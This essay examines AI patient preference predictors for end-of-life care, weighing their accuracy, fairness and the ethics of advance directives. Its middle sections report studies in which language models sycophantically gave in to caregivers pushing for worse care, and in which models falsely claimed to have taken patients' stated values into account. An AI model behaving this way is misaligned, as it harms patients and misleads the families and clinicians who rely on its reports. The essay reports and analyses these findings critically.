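In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, Starke and Jox (2024) argue that a computer could predict a patient's choice perfectly and still not respect her autonomy. In their view, respect depends on how others reach the decision and who makes it, as well as the result. A surrogate should understand the patient's reasons, which takes a shared history with her. They also think that autonomy belongs to persons, who have consciousness and free will, and that only another autonomous agent can fully recognise it.

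In Harvard Gazette's *It’s inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?*, Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, who directs Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, welcomes AI forecasts of how an illness will develop. She is less optimistic about using AI to determine what somebody would have wanted, saying, "To me it's about respect."

This argument explains why many people would feel uneasy if a machine made the decision, however accurate it was. But a doctor who follows an advance directive still respects the patient who signed it, even though the directive isn't a person either. A doctor or a daughter could use a machine's prediction in the same way. The argument is therefore much stronger against giving a machine the authority to decide than against letting people consult one.

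A human decision-maker doesn't guarantee that a patient's wishes will be respected either. *Free-Text Responses in a Nationally Representative Experimental Survey about End-of-Life Care Choices* found that people who imagined acting as someone's proxy often relied on their own experiences and values instead of the patient's stated wishes.

Starke and Jox doubt that a P4 would remain just an aid to surrogates. They predict that surrogates would be neither able nor allowed to disregard a P4 once it had proved more accurate than they are: "De facto, the P4 will decide, not the surrogate." Distress would add to the pressure, because nobody can check afterwards whether an end-of-life decision was right, and letting a machine decide is easier than living with that doubt.

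Earp and colleagues reply to a related criticism by arguing that a machine can be useful without running everything. Hospitals could adopt policies that keep families and clinicians responsible, but a policy cannot make a frightened son feel free to disagree with a computer that everyone says is usually right.

### Who defers to whom

To test the prediction, researchers would need to observe how surrogates or doctors respond to an AI prediction they disagree with. The workshop participants' acceptance of the opposite of their own choice is suggestive, but they were deciding for themselves. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* reports that German doctors' attitudes to AI prediction varied widely, but survey attitudes are a poor guide to behaviour on a ward.

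There is better evidence on the opposite problem, in which the AI gives way to the relative. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with its user at the expense of good advice. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) studies sycophancy when the user is a caregiver and someone else will bear the consequences. The researchers built 450 cases from clinical guidelines and other professional sources, divided equally among older adults, children and animals. Each case had a recommended course of action and a worse alternative. One language model played the caregiver and the model under test played the doctor or vet, for up to five rounds. In some conversations, the caregiver kept asking for the worse option while the medical facts stayed the same.

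The table covers cases in which the model gave appropriate advice when first asked a neutral question. It shows how often the advice had become inappropriate by the fifth reply.

| Model | Caregiver with no stated preference | Caregiver who wanted the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
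| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Most models resisted the caregiver at first and then gave in. When the caregiver wanted the worse option, Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate rose from 7.1% at the first reply to 42.0% at the second. Practical arguments were especially effective. When the caregiver also stressed whether the care was manageable, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 33.9% to 65.2%. This is worrying because tired families have good reasons to raise such concerns.

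In 112 of the cases about older adults, Mishra and colleagues also compared a patient who asked for the worse option with an adult child who asked for it on the patient's behalf. The failure rate rose by 35.4 percentage points when the patient asked and 33.4 when the adult child did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet a patient's preference about her own body should count for more than her son's. When the adult child wanted the worse option, the models rarely tried to find out what the patient wanted. They asked, or recommended asking, in 12.6% of the replies where their advice first became inappropriate, and in 17.5% of final replies where it stayed appropriate.

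These figures come from simulated conversations, and a language model judged the results. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations. In a matched subset, they found that the caregiver's preference raised the failure rate by 20.0 and 16.7 points, while the AI judge put the increase at 46.7. The effect is probably real but may be smaller than the table shows. The study also used decisions with a medically better answer, whereas many end-of-life choices have none. In those cases, an adviser has even less information to guide it unless it knows what the patient said.

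Sycophancy is a direct problem for the view that AI should only help surrogates. Suppose Ruth's son tells an AI adviser that he wants his mother on the ventilator, and it gradually starts to agree with him. If he then defers to the adviser, as Starke and Jox would expect, he is following his own first reaction, which now seems to have the authority of medical advice, and Ruth's wishes have never come up. A tool for surrogates should therefore start by asking what the patient said, and show her words before it discusses anyone else's preference. Telling the model to put the patient first helps only partly. In the cases about children, where a caregiver argued for the worse option in one of several styles, that instruction reduced Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate from 56.7% to 42.1%.

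### When there is no human to speak

The view also depends on having a human to speak for the patient, and some people have nobody. An isolated person could use PreCare to write a clear directive that would help her doctor, but someone would still have to apply it to events she had not foreseen. With Marchegiani's retriever, the next of kin and clinicians weigh the evidence together. If the patient had no next of kin, a clinician who had never met her would read her private messages alone.

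The Harvard Gazette asked Brendel about patients with no family and no directive. She said that if someone had avoided treatment and hospitals, the care team would assume that the person would not have wanted treatment for a life-ending illness, though she warned that this involves a lot of assumptions. The team would infer a preference from past behaviour, much as a P4 does, and possibly from less evidence. Funer and Hempeler accept that a predictor could be valuable in this situation.

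## How accurately a system can predict one person's choices

When a care team assumes a patient would refuse treatment because she always avoided hospitals, usually nobody finds out whether the team was right. Software's predictions would be just as hard to check on a ward, so researchers test it much as they test surrogates, on people who can still say what they would choose. They usually compare its accuracy with the surrogates' 68%.

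Recent systems have scored between about 70% and 82% on such tests. As with the surrogates in the stroke study, a high score means little if nearly everyone gives the same answer. *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life* analyses a survey of 1,430 Swiss people aged 58 and over. Faced with a high risk of permanent mental incapacity, 92.2% of them would forgo life-prolonging treatment, but they were split on CPR, with 58.6% in favour. An accuracy of 75% would be worse than always guessing the majority answer on the first question, but better on the second.

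### Guessing the most popular answer

A system that claims to know an individual therefore has to beat a rule that gives everyone the most popular answer. One simple measure is the share of that rule's mistakes that the system avoids:

$$s = \frac{a - b}{1 - b}$$

Here $a$ is the system's accuracy and $b$ is the accuracy of the majority rule. A score of 0 means the system is no more accurate than the majority rule, and 1 means it is always right.

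Users of ACPAgent, the Singapore prototype, reported agreeing with it 86.7% of the time. The prototype is easy to check in this way because Sim and colleagues list every participant's choice beside the agent's recommendation. Fifteen people answered each scenario.

| Scenario | Most popular choice | Correct guesses by the majority rule | Correct guesses by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Treatable infection | CPR | 12 | 12 |
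| 2. Incurable cancer, still fairly well | CPR | 8 | 12 |
| 3. Bedbound after chemotherapy | No CPR | 12 | 8 |
| 4. Long dependency, worries about cost | No CPR | 9 | 12 |
| 5. Weeks to live, family divided | No CPR | 12 | 12 |
| Total (of 75) | | 53 (70.7%) | 56 (74.7%) |

The agent predicted three more of the 75 decisions correctly than the rule did, so $s = 3/22 \approx 0.14$. It did better than the rule in scenarios 2 and 4, where participants disagreed with each other, but lost most of that lead in scenario 3, where nearly everyone refused CPR. It captured some information about individuals, but mostly by repeating each person's previous answer.

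This comparison slightly favours the rule, because the rule takes its popular answers from the same 75 decisions it is tested on. A fairer rule would predict each person's choice from those of the other 14. That changes the result only in scenario 2, where eight people chose CPR and seven refused. For each person who chose CPR, the other 14 split seven to seven, so the rule has to pick at random. For each person who refused, the others favour CPR by eight to six, so the rule is wrong. On average it now gets four right in scenario 2 instead of eight, and its total falls to 49 (65.3%). The agent's lead grows to seven decisions and $s$ to about 0.27. With only 15 people, either lead could be due to chance.

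Despite this, the more flattering figure has spread. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a system that records how a person's priorities, such as comfort and independence, shift between contexts, applies them to new medical scenarios and shows which values drive each recommendation. It also cites 86.7% agreement with "an early prototype", which is probably ACPAgent's rate of reported agreement.

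### The Swiss survey

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first working patient preference predictor. The predictor used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a long-running European survey of older people to predict whether each of them would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped. Earp and colleagues point out that Starke and Jox, who helped to build it, had earlier criticized the idea, arguing that even a perfect prediction might not respect a patient.

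The researchers trained three models. *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a Code & Cure podcast by an AI researcher and an emergency doctor, describes the data each one used. The simple model used demographic facts, including age, sex, marital status and children. The clinical model used data that hospitals already hold in electronic records, such as illnesses, smoking, weight, vaccinations and cancer screening. The personalized model added participants' answers about how much it mattered to them not to be a burden, not to die alone and to have physical contact, as well as how often they prayed and how lonely they were.

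Even the personalized model is very different from the P4 that would read Ruth's emails, because it used survey answers and everyone answered the same questions.

The researchers used fivefold cross-validation so that no model was tested on people it had been trained on. They split the participants into five groups, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group. The best average accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. All three models predicted the participants' answers more accurately than the participants' own partners did.

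The podcast's hosts give rough figures from memory. Partners were right about 58% of the time, the demographic model scored above 60%, and the personalized model scored above 70%. About 800 participants had a partner who took part. Personal information seems to have improved accuracy, perhaps by as much as ten points, although the gain could be smaller because "above 60%" is imprecise. The hosts also report that demographic facts influenced the predictions most. Both findings can be true, because a model can rely mainly on age and sex and still predict more people's choices correctly when it also has personal information, such as their dread of being a burden.

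These results look less impressive when compared with the majority rule, which predicts "yes" for everybody. If support for CPR is 58.6%, the best model has $s \approx 0.29$. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* analysed 1,469 people from the same survey and found 65.2% support after weighting the answers, which would lower $s$ to about 0.16. Both baselines are approximate because neither analysis covers exactly the people in the prediction study. The best model probably corrected between a sixth and just under a third of the majority rule's mistakes, and the demographic model may have corrected hardly any.

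The partners' 58% is about what they would have scored by always answering "yes", but many of them said they didn't know. If a fifth of partners had given that answer and the rest had been right 72.5% of the time, counting every "don't know" as a mistake would have brought their score down to 58%, even though the partners who had an opinion would have beaten the best model. Partners who admit they don't know may welcome a prediction, but it is much less useful to those who are confident and usually right.

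### Learning from a few of the person's own choices

A system could instead learn from decisions the person has already made. *Large Language Model Few-Shot Prompting with Dilemma Training Outperforms Human Surrogates in Predicting Patient Preferences* (2026) reports by far the largest gap between a machine and human surrogates. Across 12 pairs of patients and surrogates, the system correctly predicted 81.7% of the patients' choices, and the surrogates predicted 55.0%. Surrogates who saw the system's output predicted 61.7%.

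Few-shot prompting means including a few worked examples in the prompt. Here, the examples are cases in which the person has already recorded her choice, and the model uses them to predict her answer to a new case. In dilemma training, the examples are dilemmas. Dilemmas are useful because they reveal much more about a person than questions that nearly everyone answers the same way, which reveal almost nothing. One such dilemma is whether to give up a year of life or the ability to live at home.

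The three percentages correspond to 49, 33 and 37 correct predictions out of 60, which would mean five decisions per pair. Each patient then accounts for more than eight percentage points, so one person who was unusually easy or hard to predict could noticeably shift the result. The surrogates also did much worse than the usual 68%, so the cases may have been hard or the surrogates may have known little about the patients. The system's 81.7% would be excellent if the patients' choices were evenly split, because the majority rule, which guesses what most patients wanted, would then score 50%. If that rule scored 80%, the system would have added almost nothing. Beating the surrogates doesn't settle how much the system added, since the Swiss partners apparently did no better than the majority rule.

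Seeing the system's output gained the surrogates only about four correct answers in 60. They would have scored 81.7% if they had copied it, but they mostly trusted themselves, at least in an exercise where nobody's life was at stake. Starke and Jox predicted that families would end up deferring to an accurate machine. The result is reassuring for anyone worried about such deference, but it also means that giving a family a good prediction may do little to improve the family's decision.

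Larger tests have used synthetic patients. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 with a discrete choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between two options. The options here were treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost to the patient. The researchers used real answers from people with a history of cancer to generate 50 synthetic patients, each with 48 choices.

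GPT-4 was given 28 of a synthetic patient's choices as examples and predicted the other 20. It was right 70.5% of the time when every patient's examples came from the same 28 questions and 69.9% when the researchers picked the examples at random. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five examples, little better than chance, to 64% with ten, and then levelled off. Accuracy was highest when the two treatments differed most obviously.

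The result shows less about predicting an individual's choices than it seems to. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the 2026 follow-up by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, describes the earlier work as predicting average choices from homogeneous preference data. If patients all want roughly the same things, a model can score well by learning what a typical patient wants.

For the follow-up, they made the patients differ. They took a statistical model from a study of real patients' choices between donor kidneys and used it to generate 605 synthetic patients, each with their own priorities. The kidneys varied in how long they would work normally, how long they would then work poorly, and how long the patient would have to wait. In the standard form of such a model, the probability that someone picks kidney A over kidney B is:

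$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

$V_A$ and $V_B$ are the values of the two kidneys to that person, which depend on how much weight she gives each feature. The formula treats her choices as partly random, which limits how accurate any predictor can be. If $V_A$ is one unit higher than $V_B$, she picks A 73% of the time, so even a system with a perfect model of her priorities would be wrong on 27% of such choices.

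Each synthetic patient made six choices. GPT-4 had to predict one of them after seeing one, three or five of the others, and it was right 75.5%, 78.2% and 80.0% of the time, respectively. Going from one example to five therefore produced about 27 more correct predictions out of 605. That is some evidence of learning about individuals, but GPT-4 reached most of its accuracy after a single example. It could probably predict many of the choices just by assuming that people want a kidney that works well for longer and arrives sooner. Cheng and colleagues' conference abstract gives no score for GPT-4 without any examples, which would have shown how many.

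GPT-4's stated confidence also rose, from 75.6 out of 100 with one example to about 79 with three or five, and was close to its actual accuracy each time. But this comparison uses averages, so a model that reported 78% confidence in every answer would do equally well. The averages don't show whether the prediction about a particular person is doubtful, which that person's family needs to know.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives good reason to doubt that examples in a prompt are enough to predict a person's choices. Language models were shown a respondent's earlier decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, then predicted new ones. The examples produced little or no systematic improvement. Yet a small neural network, fitted separately to each respondent on the same 20 or so examples, was right 82.4% of the time when respondents had to choose and 76.1% of the time in a version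 that allowed for indecision. The examples therefore contained enough information to personalize the predictions, but the language models did not make use of it.

Deciding who deserves an organ is different from deciding about your own treatment, so this doesn't refute the dilemma-training result. But it suggests that any few-shot system should have to predict better than a simple statistical model fitted to the same answers. If the simple model predicts better, a developer could use the language model to interview the person and the statistical model to weigh her answers.

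### When the system already knows what the patient wants

An AI system may give much the same advice whether or not it is told a patient's wishes. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested this with four language models and two cases drawn from the notes of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. One patient was on chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

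Basu presented each case in 13 versions. One gave no preference, and each of the other 12 added a sentence from the patient, such as a statement that quality of life mattered more than its length. The sentences covered opposite positions on six subjects, including risk, cost and the burden of treatment. Each model recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5. Basu then measured how far the patient's sentence had moved the rating:

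$$VSI = \frac{|A_{\text{stated}} - A_{\text{control}}|}{4}$$

$A_{\text{control}}$ is the rating with no preference, $A_{\text{stated}}$ is the rating with a preference, and 4 is the largest possible change on the scale. Basu also decided in advance which way the rating should move for eight of the 12 preferences.

| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average shift, as a share of the maximum | Ratings that moved as expected |
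|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 27% | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 18% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 16% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 13% | 62.5% |

(Basu's text describes the shifts as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but the index values in the same paper give 13% to 27%.)

A small shift in the ratings can be reasonable. Someone with chest pain who worries about cost may still need the same tests, and some preferences concern how to make a decision more than how aggressive the treatment should be. Statements about risk and about quality versus length of life moved the ratings most, which is encouraging for end-of-life care. Ratings that failed to move in the expected direction are harder to justify. The differences between models with no stated preference are also a problem, because a patient who says nothing would get more aggressive advice from GPT-5.2 than from Claude 4.5 Sonnet,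 whatever her values.

In every trial with a stated preference, all four models reported that they had acknowledged the patient's values. A family should therefore give almost no weight to a system's claim that it took the patient's wishes into account. They would learn more by asking what it would have recommended if the patient had wanted the opposite.

Basu also tried six ways of changing GPT-5.2's instructions. Making it list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the average shift. Making it score each treatment against those values, or disclose its own default leaning, raised the share of expected movements from 50% to 62.5%, but this is only one more success because the test used one case and eight preferences. Basu ran each version once, the models rated their own recommendations, and newer models may behave differently. Mishra and colleagues found that models often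 give way when a caregiver keeps pushing for worse care. Together, the two studies raise the concern that one sentence from a patient may move a model less than a persistent caregiver does, though nobody has tested the two side by side.

### The answer nobody can check

All these scores depend on people saying what they would want in an imagined future, and most of them were in good health when they answered. In the Swiss analysis of 1,430 people, 93.9% had no difficulty with everyday activities and 82.5% rated their health as good or better. Only 9.3% knew that a 70-year-old whose heart stops outside hospital is very unlikely to survive until discharge. Those who knew this were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR, after adjustment for social, regional and health factors.

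A predictor can be perfectly accurate and still reproduce a person's mistake. Suppose a woman says in a survey that she wants CPR because she thinks most people survive it. A model that predicts "yes" is marked correct, but a good doctor would have corrected her belief and asked again. Researchers could partly address this problem by explaining the odds of survival before they ask, as the Singapore team did with its information sheet.

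R. Sean Morrison, a palliative care doctor quoted in *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* (Belanger, 2025), argues that decisions about hypothetical scenarios do not correlate with the decisions people have to make in real time, and that better prediction cannot fix this. The bioethicist Robert Truog objects to asking a yes-or-no question, because he thinks the answer to whether someone would want CPR is almost always "it depends". His own choice might depend on his prognosis, the cost and what his children thought. *Patient preference predictors revisited* similarly argues that these predictors ignore the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships.

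Predictions for patients who have lost capacity are hard to test for the same reason surrogates' judgments are hard to test at the bedside: the patient cannot say whether the answer is right. Earp and colleagues explain that waiting doesn't reliably solve this. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, she can never confirm the prediction. If she recovers, her answer may differ from the one she would have given before, because a serious illness can profoundly change a person's outlook.

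Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, an AI researcher working with the trauma department at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, wants to predict patients' preferences from data the hospital already collects, such as injury severity, medical history, earlier treatment choices and demographic facts. He hopes to be right about two-thirds of the time. When Belanger interviewed him in October 2025, the work was still conceptual and no patient had used the system. Ahmad said he could verify a prediction only if the patient survived and could later say whether it was right.

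Checking a model's predictions against what recovered patients say can misstate its accuracy, because patients who recover differ from those who don't. In a hypothetical hospital with 100 incapacitated patients, a model predicts that all of them would want treatment. Thirty recover, and 24 of those say they would have wanted it, so the model scores 80%. If only 28 of the 70 who die or never regain capacity would have wanted treatment, the model's real accuracy is 52%, and no one at the hospital could discover this. The test also cannot detect the worst kind of error, in which a model wrongly predicts that a patient would refuse treatment, doctors act on the prediction, and the patient dies before she can be asked.

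Emily Moin, an intensive care doctor in Pennsylvania, told Belanger that asking recovered patients what they would have said earlier doesn't give an accurate answer, because some change their minds once they know what treatment involves. She also expects hospitals to want such a system most for patients with no surrogate. Researchers would never learn the right answer for those patients, so they could not measure the model's performance or bias.

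Earp and colleagues suggest a better, though slow, test that would study people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers would predict each person's choices from earlier data only, compare the predictions with what she says shortly before losing capacity, and ask her again if she recovers. Her answers would come from someone who is ill and facing the decision, and those she gave before losing capacity would count even if she later died. The test would also partly meet Moin's objection, because researchers could seek out people who have no family while they can still speak for themselves. It would still miss anyone who loses capacity without warning, such as a young person in a car crash.

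### Who bears the errors

Do-not-resuscitate (DNR) orders, which tell clinicians not to attempt CPR, show how prediction errors could affect some groups more than others. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, cites US research in which Black and Hispanic patients were less likely than white patients to have a DNR order. He attributes the difference partly to cultural values and partly to long-standing mistrust of medicine.

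A model trained on hospital records would learn that Black patients refuse CPR less often. It could not separate the effect of patients' preferences from the effect of never having discussed the choice with them. Ahmad points out that forcing the model to recommend DNR orders at the same rate for every group wouldn't solve this, because it would erase any real differences in what people want.

The two possible mistakes also differ in how easily anyone can correct them. A wrong DNR recommendation can end the life of someone who wanted to live, while doctors and relatives can still review a decision to treat. Ahmad therefore wants developers to penalize wrong DNR recommendations more heavily. If such a mistake counts as $c$ times as bad as recommending CPR for someone who would refuse it, and $p$ is the probability that she would refuse, the system should recommend a DNR order only when:

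$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

With $c = 1$ the threshold is 50%, and with $c = 4$ it is 80%. Someone has to choose $c$, and a high value isn't necessarily the cautious option. A woman who dreaded surviving CPR with brain damage might consider unwanted resuscitation the worse mistake. Ideally, each person would choose her own value while she still could.

A common standard of fairness requires a system to make each kind of mistake at the same rate in every group. Ahmad argues that this isn't enough, because it treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious. The standard can also fail for a simpler reason. A system would meet it if, in each of two groups of 1,000 people, it correctly identified 70% of those who want CPR and 70% of those who would refuse it.

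| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Want CPR | 500 | 800 |
| Would refuse CPR | 500 | 200 |
| Correct DNR recommendations | 350 | 140 |
| Wrong DNR recommendations | 150 | 240 |
| Share of DNR recommendations that are wrong | 30% | 63% |

The system treats the groups identically by this standard, but when it recommends a DNR order for someone in group B, it is usually wrong. A doctor who had learned to trust it with patients from group A would have no warning of this.

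Developers could tell the system which group each patient belongs to, so that it required stronger evidence before recommending a DNR order in group B. But two patients with the same history and the same stated values could then get different recommendations because of their race. Ahmad would try to separate acceptable influences, such as cultural values that shape what someone wants, from unacceptable ones, such as biased records. The most direct way is to ask people about their faith, family and fears, and leave race out. But many of the patients who most need a prediction never answered any questions.

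Checking whether a model is less accurate for some groups than others takes far more people than most of these studies have. Suppose the Swiss researchers wanted to compare their model's accuracy for Italian and German speakers. The related Swiss analysis included 1,430 people, with 1,037 from the German-speaking region and 48 from the Italian-speaking one. If a model got 30% of those 48 people wrong, its true error rate for Italian speakers could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 43%.

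## When earlier wishes should bind later ones

Even if a system recorded a woman's wishes perfectly at 60 and again at 75, the two records could conflict, and her doctor would have to choose between them. If she still had capacity at 75, the later wish would replace the earlier one, because people are entitled to change their minds. If she had dementia by then, the doctor would have to work out whether she had changed her mind or lost the ability to decide. How often such conflicts arise depends partly on how stable people's wishes are.

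### How often people change their minds

Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, reviewed 59 studies that followed patients' end-of-life wishes over time. Only 24 gave enough data to calculate the share of wishes that stayed the same, and in 17 of those the share was above 70%. Seriously ill patients generally changed their wishes less than older adults without a serious illness. People with more education and people who had done advance care planning also changed theirs less. Wishes to forgo a treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive one.

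These findings are fairly encouraging for anyone relying on a written refusal, but even in the more reassuring studies, up to 30% of wishes changed, which is a lot when the decision is about life support. The studies also differed so much in their methods that Auriemma and colleagues would not combine them into one estimate.

A more recent review reached the opposite conclusion. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) covered 25 newer studies with a total of 5,711 patients. In 10 of those studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences.

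The two reviews disagree less than they seem to. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if she changed her answer even once, and some studies asked up to seven times. Among the better studies, each extra round of questions was associated with an increase of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients who changed their answers. The length of the follow-up made no measurable difference.

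Some of this could be noise. Suppose that nobody's settled view ever changes, but each time researchers ask a yes-or-no question, every patient has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer because she is tired or misunderstands. The probability that her answers are not all the same after $n$ rounds is:

$$1 - (0.9^n + 0.1^n)$$

After two rounds, 18% of these patients would count as unstable, and after seven, 52% would, although none of them had changed her mind.

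Patients' preferences also change for reasons that matter. Murali and colleagues linked these changes to health, mood and how well patients understood their prognosis. In one study, patients who felt helpless or hopeless were more likely to move towards quality of life as their goal. In another, those who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive care. Neither change necessarily reflects new values, so a patient's latest answer isn't automatically the best guide, even when she has capacity. If that answer is out of character, someone should ask her again.

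The reviews also differ on whether planning helps. Murali and colleagues found no clear evidence that planning makes wishes more stable, and they want it to prepare patients and families for decisions as they arise. This is sensible while the patient can take part. But a patient with advanced dementia can't make the decision, so her family has to rely on what she said earlier.

Neither review can show how much those earlier words should count, because a stability study needs participants who can explain what they want. The evidence is also limited because, according to *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, most research on older people covers white adults living in the community in North America or Europe.

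### Margo's directive

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in what looked like random order, and didn't seem able to remember names. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo, years earlier and with full capacity, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

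Dworkin thought her refusal should stand. He had set out much of the argument in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), which starts by asking why anyone should respect a choice that is bad for the person making it. He rejected the answer that people usually know their own interests best, because we also let people do things they themselves think are bad for them. We let smokers smoke even if they wish they didn't, and we let a patient refuse treatment so that someone else can have it. The answer he rejected would have given Margo's directive little weight, since people are poor judges of conditions they have never experienced.

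Dworkin argued that autonomy allows each person to shape a life according to her own values. Someone who refuses in advance to be kept alive with dementia is judging what her whole life should be like, and autonomy protects that kind of decision. Dworkin called the right to have these earlier decisions respected "precedent autonomy". In his view, Margo, his example of a person with dementia, could have cancelled her refusal while she was able to direct her own life, but her present wishes don't cancel it now that she can't.

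Dworkin admitted that this has "austere consequences" for a patient who begs for treatment she once refused in writing. He said that we might be unable to deny her, or might have other good reasons to help her, but that treating her would still violate her autonomy.

He also argued that following the directive could be good for Margo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains his distinction between experiential interests (having enjoyable experiences) and critical interests (seeing what one values come about). A sailor who loved his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, so it makes sense to look after the boat for his sake even after he dies. Margo could likewise still have an interest in avoiding a life she thought undignified, even after she can no longer understand that interest.

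### Dresser's reply

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser rejects Dworkin's view that a patient's earlier wishes take priority. According to the encyclopedia, she argued in 1986 that a surrogate's decision can affect only the patient's present and future, so it should serve the interests the patient has now. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argued that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life.

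Dresser later gave another reason to distrust what Margo wrote. Her *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018) cites research showing that people often overestimate how much illness or injury would reduce their well-being. Many people adapt to a new disability and enjoy life more than outsiders expect, and caregivers report the same of many people with dementia. Dresser wants anyone planning for dementia to read accounts by people who live with it.

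This objection is strong if a woman refused treatment because she expected to be miserable. It is much weaker if she wrote, "I know I may be perfectly happy, and I still don't want my life to end that way," because she has made no forecasting mistake and Dworkin's argument applies to her in full. Margo's reasons for refusing therefore matter a good deal, but few directives include such reasons.

Dresser also raised a more radical possibility, that severe dementia changes someone's psychology so much that a different individual now exists. In that case, the earlier Margo would have been giving orders about somebody else's life. Dworkin believed a person survives even the most serious dementia, but conceded that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if he were wrong. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock thought the earlier person might keep something like a property right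 over a successor who was no longer a person. The encyclopedia notes that claiming such a right over a conscious being is controversial.

Dresser's case doesn't depend on this claim and is probably stronger without it. If a new individual had replaced Margo, it would be hard to explain why Margo's savings should pay for the nursing home or why her old friends should visit. Jeff McMahan offers a less extreme version, in which the same individual survives but her earlier and later selves have less reason to care about each other as the psychological ties between them weaken. Even so, he would give priority to the earlier self when the later one is no longer a person, partly because he doubts that someone with severe dementia has a strong interest in living longer.

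### Jaworska and the ability to value

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska accepts that a person's present wishes have authority only if she has certain abilities, but thinks Dworkin chose the wrong ones. She disputes his claims that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests and have lost the capacity for autonomy.

According to Jaworska, Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines two abilities, holding values and working out how to act on them. Alzheimer's disease can damage the second long before the first. Suppose a woman once prized her independence above all else and refused in advance any life-prolonging treatment if she developed dementia. Now she has dementia and no longer cares about independence. She still cares deeply about her family, but her memory is too poor for her to arrange to see them. Dworkin would follow her earlier refusal because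 she can't run her own life. Jaworska would treat her because she still values her family, and her surrogate can arrange the visits.

It isn't clear whether Margo still holds values, which is where Jaworska draws the line. She might paint because she thinks it worth doing, or because she likes the feel of the brush. If painting is only a pleasant habit, she may no longer hold any values. The encyclopedia describes an unpublished argument by Jaworska that even then Margo's interest in staying alive should prevail, because a period of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life. Seana Shiffrin requires less than Jaworska does, holding that the ability to make choices and control one's own experience is enough to give present wishes authority.

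Jaworska's view seems the most convincing for moderate dementia, when a patient may still care about particular people or about being useful. But applying it requires someone to distinguish the patient's values from their pleasures, and the patient may struggle to explain either. A surrogate who wants to keep her mother alive could easily interpret whatever her mother enjoys as something she values.

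### What a system should do with the directive

Suppose Margo's refusal is stored in an AI system that her doctor can consult. The three views give the system different jobs.

| View | What should decide | What the system should do with the refusal | What it would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | The decision she made while she could direct her own life | Present it as binding | Whether she had this situation in mind, and whether she withdrew the refusal while she still could |
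| Dresser | How each option would affect her now | Present it as background that her present well-being can outweigh | How she is faring, and whether treatment would distress her |
| Jaworska | What she values now, for as long as she values anything | Present it with any evidence of her current values | What she still cares about, as opposed to what she merely enjoys |

Dworkin thought precedent autonomy requires evidence of an actual past decision about the circumstances the patient is now in. Software can store a record of such a decision, so his argument supports an AI advocate that presents a refusal Margo really made. He thought it was not enough to show that refusing treatment would fit a patient's habits and way of life, because autonomy is people's freedom to construct their own lives, even inconsistent ones. On his view, a P4 that infers a refusal from Margo's emails would not have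 the authority of a real refusal, and its prediction could help only in judging what would be best for her.

On the other two views, a system that holds only old records lacks the most important evidence, which the nurse who watches Margo paint does have. This matters for the agent Sim and colleagues describe, which changes with the person while she has capacity and stays fixed after she loses it. Fixing the agent at that point is convenient and protects her from meddling relatives, but it also builds in something close to Dworkin's answer.

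Dworkin distinguished the ability to make a particular medical decision from the general ability to run one's life by one's own values. A woman with mild dementia may be unable to weigh the risks of surgery but still make stable choices that fit the way she has always lived. Dworkin would say that she remains in charge of her life. An AI system that held her to her earlier wishes the first time she failed a capacity assessment would give those wishes more authority than he would.

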